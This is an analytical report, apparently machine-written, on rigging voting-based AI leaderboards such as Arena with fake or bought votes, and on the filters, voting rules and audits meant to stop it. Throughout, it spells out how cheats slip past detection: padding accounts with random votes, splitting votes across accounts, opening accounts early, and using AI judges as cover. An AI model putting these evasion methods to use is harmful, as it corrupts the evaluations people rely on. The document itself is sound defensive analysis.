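| Which battles end in a vote | Votes only when one model appears | A cheat can also vote in other battles |
| Choice of winner | One model winning far more often than it does with other voters | Some honest voters strongly prefer one model's style |

Chatbot Arena was already using some of these signals in 2024. According to Zhao and colleagues, it compared the votes from each network address with past voting patterns, so a cheat who kept changing addresses could avoid building up a record.

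A voter's choice of when to vote could be the most revealing evidence. App reviewers can be linked by the apps they choose in common, but arena voters choose only whether to vote on the models they are shown, not which models appear. If the arena draws evenly from 129 models, about one honest voter in 2,000 will have the same model in all of their first three votes. A cheat who votes only when the target model appears, and never misidentifies it, will always produce this pattern.

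Direct voters can disguise themselves with almost no loss of effect. In simulations by Min and colleagues, those who cast ordinary votes in battles without the target model raised it about as many places as those who skipped such battles.

### What the stores' yearly counts leave out

According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts in 2025 and deactivated 40.4 million accounts. It also blocked nearly 195 million of the 1.3 billion ratings and reviews it processed, or 15%. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on its Play store in the same year, including some meant to lower an app's rating, but did not say how many it processed.

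These figures show that the stores catch a lot of fraud, but not what share they catch. If Apple's 195 million were 95% of all fraudulent ratings and reviews, about 10 million got through. If they were only half, another 195 million got through, and nearly 18% of the ratings and reviews Apple accepted were fraudulent. Apple's count also doesn't show how many honest reviews it blocked by mistake.

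A higher count from one year to the next also does not prove that a store has improved, since fraudsters may have tried more often. Counts of rejected account creations are especially hard to interpret, because one script may make thousands of attempts.

To estimate how many fake reviews a store's filter misses, researchers need fakes they can identify without it. When Hernandez and colleagues wrote their paper, Google Play was still showing 217,041 reviews from the 10,310 Gmail accounts on their fraud workers' devices. Some of those reviews may have been honest, and the researchers didn't know how many others Google had already removed. But an average of 21 reviews per account had survived, so Google was clearly missing many fakes.

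An arena could measure more directly how many false votes its filter misses by asking trusted testers to cast some in whatever way they liked. It would keep those votes out of the public ranking and count how many the filter caught. Readers would learn more from the published share of test votes caught than from a count of deleted votes, though the result would apply only to the methods the testers tried.

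### Comparing one voter with the crowd

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a likelihood test for finding dishonest voters. It assumes that honest people have broadly similar preferences, so someone who keeps making unlikely choices deserves suspicion. The test has four steps:

1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an honest voter is to make each choice.
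2. Multiply these probabilities for all of one voter's choices to get L, the likelihood of the whole record.
3. Calculate T = −2 ln L, which is larger for a less likely record.
4. Simulate many honest voters and flag the real one if fewer than 1% of the simulated records have a T at least as large.

For example, if honest voters prefer one model to another 80% of the time, a vote for the more popular model adds 0.45 to T and a vote for the less popular one adds 3.22. Honest voters sometimes choose the less popular model too, so a few such votes don't prove anything, but a voter who casts far too many of them will eventually stand out.

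In the paper's simulations, the test could identify a cheat who always backed the target model and voted at random in other battles. It failed when the cheat used the public ranking to choose between the other models. The test flags only unlikely choices, so even someone who always picked the higher-ranked model would pass, although no honest voter agrees with the crowd every time. An arena could also flag voters who follow the ranking too closely, but a cheat could then vote for the lower-ranked model occasionally.

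The paper's remedy is for the arena to keep its true scores private and publish scores with random noise added. A cheat who voted according to the published scores would make slightly different choices from honest voters, and the arena could check which set of scores better explained the votes. In the simulations, more noise made cheats easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks.

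Adding enough noise to the published scores to expose a cheat quickly would make the order at the top meaningless. Suppose two models are equally good, but the noise puts one 10 points ahead. Honest voters choose it 50% of the time, while a cheat who votes in line with the published scores chooses it 51.4% of the time. The arena would need about 11,000 such votes for the evidence to favour cheating by 100 to 1. If the false gap were 100 points, it would need only about 120 votes, but Arena's top two text models were 4 points apart in mid-November.

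A cheat could estimate the true scores despite the random noise, because Arena releases its ranking code and some of its voting data. The noise could also decide who gets paid in prediction markets, which settle on the published scores. And a cheat can do without the ranking by having an AI model judge the answers in battles that don't matter to the scheme.

### Hiding among ordinary votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences, including a simple check for repeated behaviour. If a user skipped or tied a long run of battles, the arena discarded that user's next 200 votes. Even with a threshold of 100 identical actions in a row, the check removed 80% of the gain from direct voting. A cheat can defeat it by casting random votes between appearances of the target model. The check could also penalise honest people who use an arena mainly to chat, since most battles end without a vote.

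The researchers then tried the likelihood test on indirect voting, in which the cheat also votes in battles between other models. The test worked well against a cheat who used the full voting record to choose the most helpful votes. But when about 20% of that cheat's votes were ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. A simpler version, which needs only the public scores, was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

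Because a cheat can spread votes over many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes. Their filter discarded a vote if past results had made the losing model a strong favourite. The table shows how many places the target still gained with the filter. Without it, the target gained about 5 places from direct voting and about 10 from indirect voting.

| Discard an upset if the favourite's chance of winning was above | Direct voting | Indirect voting with the full voting record | Indirect voting with public scores only |
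|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Indirect voting kept more than half of its effect even under the strictest filter. Many false votes that help an attacker are unsurprising. The nine votes that Oyarhoseini and colleagues added changed the top model but included no upsets, so this filter would have kept them all.

The filter would also distort the ranking produced by honest votes. At the 70% threshold, it applies to every pair of models rated more than 147 points apart. If the favourite in such a pair wins 75% of the time, a quarter of honest votes are upsets. The filter deletes them all, so the favourite wins every remaining battle and the gap between the models looks larger than it is. A good model with a few unlucky early results would also struggle to recover, because the filter would delete its wins over much higher-rated rivals.

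### Careful voters who disagree

An arena might instead compare several people's votes on the same pair of answers and distrust anyone who often disagrees with the rest. A small study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this would remove many careful voters. The four students in the study had unlimited time and could ask questions, yet they often disagreed. Agreement was measured with 20 kappa values, of which only two reached 0.2 and five were below zero, meaning less agreement than expected by chance.

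Agreement among the students was poor even when they compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o. Their kappa was 0.20 for writing style and 0.10 for reasoning.

The study used open questions such as how to improve the education system. People would probably agree more about whether a calculation is correct or a program runs, so an agreement check might work for some mathematics and coding prompts. But a cheat could avoid it by asking open questions. The arena could respond by giving those questions less weight, but it would then measure less of what people use AI for.

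Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, because individual disagreements partly cancel out over many votes. This comparison needs far more votes per person than most visitors cast. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices. Doing so might make careless voters think harder, but a cheat can now have AI write a plausible explanation for any vote.

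### Honest accounts among the flagged

Even an accurate filter flags many honest accounts when fake ones are rare. Suppose an arena has 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fake. The filter catches 80% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 800 fake accounts and 990 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

A wrong-flag rate of 1% is not unusually careless. The likelihood test uses a 1% threshold, so it would flag up to about 1% of honest voters even if its picture of them were perfect. The balance depends heavily on how common false accounts are:

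| False accounts among 100,000 | False accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |

Nobody knows how many of an arena's accounts are fake, so its operators don't know which row applies to it. They shouldn't treat a flag as proof of cheating, and certainly not as grounds for accusing a lab.

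Leaving flagged votes out of the ranking is milder than closing accounts. In the example, the arena would lose only 1% of its honest voters' accounts, which would hardly matter if the mistakes were random, but they might not be. A filter that compares people with the majority is more likely to flag those who prefer short answers, write in a less common language or work in a specialist field. Removing their votes would make the ranking reflect the majority's taste even more.

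The arena could also ask flagged users for stronger proof of identity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* mentions this approach, known as risk-based authentication. In the example, 1,790 people would face the extra check instead of 100,000. Honest users could clear themselves, though some would probably leave. Real people who sell their votes would also pass.

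The filter also raises a cheat's costs. If it catches a share d of false accounts, a cheat who replaces every lost account needs 1/(1 − d) times as many, or five times as many if the filter catches 80%. At the US text-message price, the accounts for the 45,000-interaction attack, with a limit of 20 interactions each, would then cost $2,925 instead of $585. That might stop a fan, but the filter would have to catch more than 99% of false accounts to make them cost more than the $62,500 that the bettor in the earlier example could gain.

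### Why vote limits make detection harder

Rate limits force a cheat to use more accounts, but they also leave less evidence in each one. Suppose honest voters choose a model in 60% of its battles and a cheat always chooses it. Only about 0.6% of honest voters (0.6¹⁰) would choose it ten times out of ten, so ten votes are enough for a test with a 1% threshold. With four votes, the test can't flag the cheat, because 13% of honest voters would also choose the model every time.

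The table applies this to the simulated attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank, which needed 696 votes. It assumes a cost of $0.26 per account and leaves out votes cast by mistake.

| How often the target appears | Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Votes for the target per account | Chance that an honest voter has the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as 128 other models | 20 | 2,250 | $585 | 0.3 | Too few votes to test |
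| As often as 128 other models | 100 | 450 | $117 | 1.5 | About 45% |
| As often as 128 other models | 650 | 70 | $18 | 10 | 0.6% |
| In a fifth of battles | 20 | 174 | $45 | 4 | 13% |
| In a fifth of battles | 50 | 70 | $18 | 10 | 0.6% |

No limit in the table makes the accounts both expensive and easy to detect. With a limit of 20, most accounts in the longer attack never vote for the target. Once the limit is high enough for each account to be detected, the whole set costs $18. An account limited to 20 interactions also can never trigger the check for 100 identical actions in a row.

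A patient cheat can also make each account look less suspicious by sometimes voting against the target. An honest voter is as unlikely to choose the target in 32 of 40 battles as in ten out of ten. A cheat who chooses the target 80% of the time, instead of always, halves the effect of each vote but can cast four times as many before looking equally suspicious.

The arena therefore has to combine evidence from many accounts, but adding up all of a model's votes isn't enough. The 696 false votes would raise Gemini's share of wins only from 60% to about 61.3%, and the arena has no independent record of the true share, which is what it uses the votes to measure.

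An arena can also group accounts by something other than how they voted, such as when they opened, which addresses they used or how similar their prompts are. Suppose 50 accounts opened within the same hour and each voted in two battles involving the same model. Two votes would be too few to make any single account look unusual, but if the model won 85 of the 100 battles instead of the expected 60, the group's result would be about five standard deviations above expectation.

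The arena has to choose its groups before looking at the votes. If it groups people by the model they voted for, it will find that each group prefers that model. It also has to allow for the number of groups it tests, because a 1% threshold applied to 1,000 honest groups will flag about ten by chance. Some honest groups, such as a class of programming students trying the same exercise, also have good reason to share a preference.

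Group checks should work best against someone cheating in a hurry, such as a bettor who opens hundreds of accounts the day before a market settles. A seller who opens accounts over several months, rents addresses in different places and uses varied prompts would leave fewer connections between the accounts. Real users recruited through a private chat might have no connection that the arena can see, since each would vote only a few times, from an established account on a personal device.

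## Counting votes so that false ones matter less, and correcting the ranking afterwards

Some bought votes will get past every check and filter, particularly those that real people cast from their own accounts. An arena can still reduce their effect by changing how it counts votes, and it can undo part of the damage when fraud is discovered.

### Can a voting rule make extra accounts useless?

Researchers call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting again under another name. Majority rule fails this test, since every extra vote helps its side. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules pass when extra accounts are free. He considered only rules that treat all options alike and never leave people worse off for having voted. They all work like this:

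1. With some fixed probability, ignore the votes and pick an option at random.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random.
3. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, choose it. If anyone disagrees, toss a coin.

Under such a rule, a coin toss decides the result even when the vote is a million to one. To make extra accounts useless, an arena would have to ignore how many people support each side, which is what it exists to measure. Removing chance doesn't help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters can rank the options in any order, no rule without chance meets all of these conditions.

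The result changes if each extra vote costs something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied a choice between two options, A and B. Each person's first vote is free, and each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. If A is ahead and both options have at least one vote, the best rule is

P(A wins) = min{1, ½ + c × (votes for A − votes for B)}

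An extra vote raises A's chance of winning by at most c, the cost of casting it, so a voter never gains by adding one. With c = 0.15, a result of three votes to two gives A a 65% chance, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. The result is random only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). Large electorates rarely split that evenly, so the rule almost always picks the majority's favourite. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, later allowed the costs to take any form.

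Arena votes are very cheap compared with what a bettor can win. The table applies the formula to the bettor in the earlier example, whose contracts pay $125,000.

| What each false vote costs | Lead needed to remove chance from the result |
|---|---|
| $0.013 (a US text-message check shared by 20 votes) | 4.8 million votes |
| $0.26 (a US text-message check for every vote) | 240,000 votes |
| $30 (a resold World ID for every vote) | 2,083 votes |

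Arena's top text model had 4,273 votes in mid-November, so even the last row requires an enormous lead. The calculation is only a rough guide because an arena ranks hundreds of models rather than two.

The rule also fails if several people share the cost. With c = 0.15 and two votes on each side, if A's supporters each cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, and each supporter gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it is far less useful. If c = 0.1 and A has between a third and two-thirds of the support, this second rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. A laboratory's owners, staff and fans all gain from the same rank, so an arena has to expect them to share the cost.

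### Giving experienced voters more weight

An arena could make it harder to sway the ranking with false votes by giving more weight to voters with a good record. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, PeerBench, in which contributors write private tests for AI models and reviewers rate the tests. Reviewers start with a neutral reputation, which then depends on how closely their ratings match the final consensus. Ratings from reviewers with better reputations count for more. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

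Reviewers can see the ratings others have already given the same test, so they could build a reputation by copying them. An arena that rewarded agreement would have a similar problem, because a cheat could vote in line with the public ranking in battles that don't matter to the scheme.

Giving more weight to experienced voters instead would reduce the influence of most honest voters, who vote only a few times. Suppose an arena has 10,000 honest votes, of which 8,000 come from people who have voted fewer than 20 times. If the arena counts those 8,000 at a tenth of their value, the honest votes have a total weight of 2,800. A hundred false votes from new accounts would have a weight of 10, and their share of the total would fall from 1% to 0.4%. But if the cheat had built up the accounts' voting histories first, the same hundred votes would count in full and their share would rise to 3.4%.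 The weighting would also make the margins of error about 1.6 times as wide, even without fraud.

Building up accounts is cheap. At $0.06 per vote, giving five accounts 20 practice votes each would cost $6. The fake reviewers Martens and Maalej identified in Apple's store had longer records than ordinary reviewers, so weighting reviews by experience would have given them extra influence.

### Counting new accounts' votes later

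Delaying votes from new accounts treats newcomers more fairly. The arena would count these votes in full, but only after, for example, two weeks. Honest newcomers would eventually have full influence, and the operator would have time to look for links between accounts. A bettor who opened hundreds of accounts the day before a market settled would gain nothing.

Cheats could get around a two-week delay by opening their accounts earlier. Polymarket's June 2026 contract was trading more than a month before it settled, which left enough time to do this. The arena would also have to treat all logged-out visitors as new, since they have no account age to check.

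The delay would affect new models most. If a model collected 1,000 votes within a few days, it would take about two weeks for most of them to count. The delay helps only if the arena finds the false votes in time, and in Apple's Chinese store the full correction could take six months.

### Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models

A laboratory can also distort the ranking by entering extra models, even if every vote on them is honest. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding ten copies of a model that beat a target model's rivals but lost to the target. One target rose from 19th to 4th place, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

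Fleisig and colleagues base their defence on Nauru's variant of the Borda count, in which a first choice earns one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point. Research they cite found that strategic voting and fielding extra candidates seemed much less effective in Nauru than under the ordinary Borda count used in Kiribati.

To apply the idea to an arena, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head records. They then multiply each model's wins by a weight that depends on its rank r:

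w = (1 − β) + β/r

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 1 gives the full "harmonic" weighting. At β = 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth-ranked model as 0.325.

The table shows the largest gain any target got from inserted models and the average of the targets' best gains. The last column is calculated from the reported correlation with the ordinary ranking, for the 1,485 possible pairs among 55 models.

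| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs of models that change order without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but raises the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81. An operator might do better with 0.50, which lowers both gains and changes the honest ranking less. With either value, the method prevents the most extreme gains but leaves the typical attack about as effective as before.

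The weights also widen the gaps between scores. If two models have equally good records but one ranks first and the other second, each win counts as 1 for the first and 0.625 for the second at β = 0.75. By the formula, that alone would put the first model about 82 points ahead. The scores would no longer predict how often one model beats another, and a few false votes that swapped the top two would give the new leader a large lead. Fleisig and colleagues tested the weights only against inserted models, so the weights' effect on bought votes is unknown.

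### Balancing the kinds of question

In strategic prompting, a cheat asks questions that suit one model. To counter this, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving every group equal weight, though they did not test the idea. With equal weights, a flood of Hungarian prompts would not increase Hungarian's influence on the ranking.

However, equal weights would make small groups very attractive to vote buyers. With 100,000 battles in 40 languages, each language would have the weight of 2,500 battles. If one language had only 20 battles, each of its votes would count as much as 125 average votes.

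An arena could avoid this by fixing each group's weight at its usual share of traffic. If Hungarian normally made up 0.02% of prompts, it would keep that weight however many Hungarian prompts arrived. The arena would have to update the shares as honest use changed, so a cheat could still shift them slowly.

Any such scheme protects only the prompt groups that the arena has defined. Arena already sorts prompts by occupational field and labels 5.5% of them as expert-level. But a cheat could choose a narrower kind of question that falls within a large group and suits the favoured model.

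Fleisig and colleagues also propose a method that needs no fixed groups. It replaces a model's strength in each battle with a sum over all similar prompts and answers in the data:

s(x) = Σ e^(θ of the model that wrote z) × K(x, z)

Here x is one prompt with its answer, z runs over every prompt and answer in the data, and K is larger when x and z are more alike. Many similar battles would then have less effect than the same number of varied ones. Fleisig and colleagues give only the theory. Computing K directly for the 18 million or so answers behind Arena's text votes would take about 170 trillion comparisons, so an arena would need a shortcut.

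### Several entries from one maker

As with private testing, a company can gain from luck by entering the same model more than once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this helps the company if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first and the arena has enough models and votes. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

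Hays and colleagues simulated honest votes using Arena's published scores from January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were largest on leaderboards with fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, including those for coding and expert prompts, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

A simple limit on similar models is hard to enforce, because the arena may not see how a model works and the maker can alter each copy slightly. Hays and colleagues instead ask each maker to rank its own models. Their method, You-Rank-We-Rank, fits the scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its maker ranked above it.

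If two identical copies score 1500 and 1510, and the maker ranked the first copy higher, both end up with 1500. If it ranked the second copy higher, the scores stay as they are. The maker has to choose before it sees the votes, so on average its top copy does no better than a single entry would. In the simulations, extra copies gained almost nothing under this method. The rankings were also more accurate, even when makers made moderate mistakes ranking their own models.

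The proofs assume that all models enter at the same time, while a real arena adds them continuously. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a company could submit one copy, look at its score, and then keep adding new copies, placing them above the first, until one scored high by chance. An arena could prevent this by barring companies from placing a new model above an old one, but new models are usually better.

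You-Rank-We-Rank would also give rivals a new way to attack. In early September 2026, Anthropic had the top three text models, with scores of 1507, 1505 and 1504, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The third was Anthropic's newest. If Anthropic had ranked that model first, the method would have lowered the other two to 1504. If a rival had then used false votes to push the newest model down to 1494, the other two would have fallen with it, leaving all three level with a Google model in eighth place.

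A variant of the method reduces this risk by applying the maker's order only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. A rival could then pull the other models down only until the intervals no longer overlapped.

### Ties and a second opinion

Hays and colleagues point out that an arena could rank models in groups instead of individually, so that a tiny lead would no longer put one model first. To beat a model outright, a cheat would have to separate the two models' confidence intervals. In tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, this took 13 times as many changes on average.

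Arena has moved the other way and now gives each model a unique rank, showing ties only in the rank spread. In the September ranking, the top two models scored 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4, so either could be better. IT之家 explained that differences within the margin of error count as ties, but still reported that the first model had kept the top spot.

Small campaigns could still work if the arena ranked models in groups, because a model just below the edge of a group might need only a few votes to cross it. Overlapping score ranges also don't sort models into neat groups, since A can overlap with B, and B with C, when A and C don't overlap. As long as the arena publishes exact scores, betting sites can ignore the groups.

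An arena could also publish how many false votes each lead would survive. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* takes a similar approach. It starts from the premise that checks such as CAPTCHAs only limit false names, and looks for a statistical way to judge whether the right option won. It assumes that voters independently use varying numbers of identities, which describes fans with a few extra accounts better than one buyer with 2,250.

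A panel of verified voters would give the arena a second ranking to compare with the public one. With 1,000 panel votes on a model, the panel's margin is about 22 points. If the public margin is 5 points, the comparison would reveal only differences of about 23 points or more and would miss most of the attacks simulated so far. Narrowing the panel's margin to 5 points would lower that threshold to about 7 points and, by the earlier estimate, cost nearly $9,700 per model.

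A gap between the panel's ratings and the public's doesn't prove fraud, because panel members may have different tastes. The arena could reduce this problem by asking the panel to judge the same pairs of answers as the public. It should also compare the gap with the gaps for similar models. If the panel rates every talkative model 20 points lower than the public does, a 20-point gap for one of them is little evidence of fraud.

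### Removing the votes and refitting the scores

Once an arena has found a group of false accounts, it should delete all their votes, including those in battles without the favoured model. Some of those may be indirect votes, and others may be random votes that bought voters cast to look normal.

If some of the flagged accounts were honest, deleting only their votes for the favoured model would push its score too low. For example, a model might have 20,071 honest votes, with wins in 60% of those battles, plus 500 false wins. The arena flags the false votes and, by mistake, 500 honest ones, of which 300 are wins and 200 are losses. Deleting all 1,000 flagged votes returns the score to its true value. Deleting only the wins removes the 300 honest wins but keeps the 200 honest losses, which leaves the score about 4 points too low.

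The arena then refits every model's score, since false votes for one model also affect the others. Arena has made similar corrections. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes and reported minimal changes in rank. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although its changelog gives no reason.

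In a fraud notice, an arena should say when the false votes arrived, how many it removed, and how each affected model's score and rank changed. Arena set a good example to follow when it changed its Agent Arena scores in autumn 2026. It explained what had been wrong with the old calculations and promised to publish past scores recalculated with the new ones.

The arena also has to correct any data it has released. Fleisig and colleagues warn that researchers may reuse an arena's prompts in later tests, which would then favour models like the one the cheat promoted. If an arena suspects fraud before a market settles, it could mark the affected scores as under review without accusing the models' makers.

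### Why the model that gained should not be punished automatically

If an arena tried to deter fraud by removing any model that benefits from false votes, rivals could get a model removed by casting obviously fake votes for it. By the earlier formula, lowering a model with 20,071 votes by 10 points takes about 480 false votes against it. A similar number in its favour could take it off the leaderboard altogether.

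Severely penalizing a model for receiving fake votes would also make those votes less reliable evidence of who was behind them. When there is no penalty, they probably come from someone who wants the model to do well. A severe penalty would give rivals a reason to cast them too, so they could just as easily be the source, and the vote record alone may not show who was responsible.

The app-store trade shows that a developer could easily frame a competitor, since a buyer of fake reviews could name the competitor's app. The developers who told Farooqi and colleagues that they hadn't known about paid installs of their apps may have been lying, but a store that punished them based on the installs alone could have punished innocent companies. This evidence includes no proven case of a developer framing a competitor.

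Arena's policy lists some reasons for removing a model, such as its maker withdrawing access within 30 days or releasing a different version from the one tested. A rival can't easily cause either. The policy sets no penalty for a maker that buys votes.

An arena could punish a maker when it has evidence of who arranged the votes, such as payment records, written instructions or votes from the company's own offices. Even office votes could come from an employee acting alone. Suitable penalties include a public statement and a temporary ban on private testing. Requiring a deposit from makers would only make it more attractive to frame them, unless the arena needed the same evidence before keeping the deposit. In PeerBench, the deposits belong to the people who write and review the tests, so the penalty falls on those who misbehave.

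Removing a model can also harm other models' rankings. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting an influential model and all its battles could reorder much of the ranking. In the data used by Fleisig and colleagues, including or leaving out one family of models moved others by up to four places, partly by chance. An arena can avoid the problem by hiding a model from the table but keeping its honest battles in the calculation. Arena already counts battles involving models it no longer lists.

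### What outsiders can check

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 that Arena has released. Outsiders can use such data to refit the scores and to see whether the mix of questions has changed. The results apply only to the votes in the sample, not to the current leaderboard.

They can also track scores over time, as *Arena AI Model ELO History* does to look for models that got worse after release. A similar chart could show a sudden rise just before a market settles, but a score can also jump because honest votes arrive, rivals enter or the method changes.

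Outside checks have worked well for questions about how Arena treats companies. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Finding bought votes is harder. If an arena released 140,000 of 9.2 million votes at random, the sample would include only about ten of the 696 false votes in the Gemini attack, and without voter identifiers, nothing in the data would link them.

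Further releases would make different checks possible:

| What the arena would release | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| A random number for each voter, changed every month | Whether a few voters supply many of a model's wins |
| The day of each vote | Whether support for a model arrives in bursts |
| Whether the voter was logged in, and the account's rough age | Whether new or logged-out voters prefer different models |
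| The number of votes each filter removed, by model | Whether filtering affects some makers more than others |
| How often the arena showed each model | How long a cheat would have to wait for it |

Releasing voter numbers with the prompts would create a privacy risk. One of a voter's prompts might mention their town and another their employer, and together these could identify them. The arena could instead publish voter numbers and votes in one dataset and prompts in another, drawn from different battles so that nobody could match them.

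Publishing exactly which votes a filter removed would help cheats learn to avoid it. Publishing only the number of votes removed for each model would reveal much less, and the arena could release the details after replacing the filter. PeerBench similarly keeps its tests private while they are in use and publishes them afterwards.

An independent auditor could examine the complete records under a confidentiality agreement. To show that nobody had altered them, the arena could publish a hash of each day's vote file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. PeerBench uses this technique to stop contributors from changing their tests after submitting them. The auditor could check that the records matched the published codes, rerun the filters and recalculate the ranking. Matching codes wouldn't show that the votes were honest, but the auditor could use data that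 can't be made public to look for connections between accounts.
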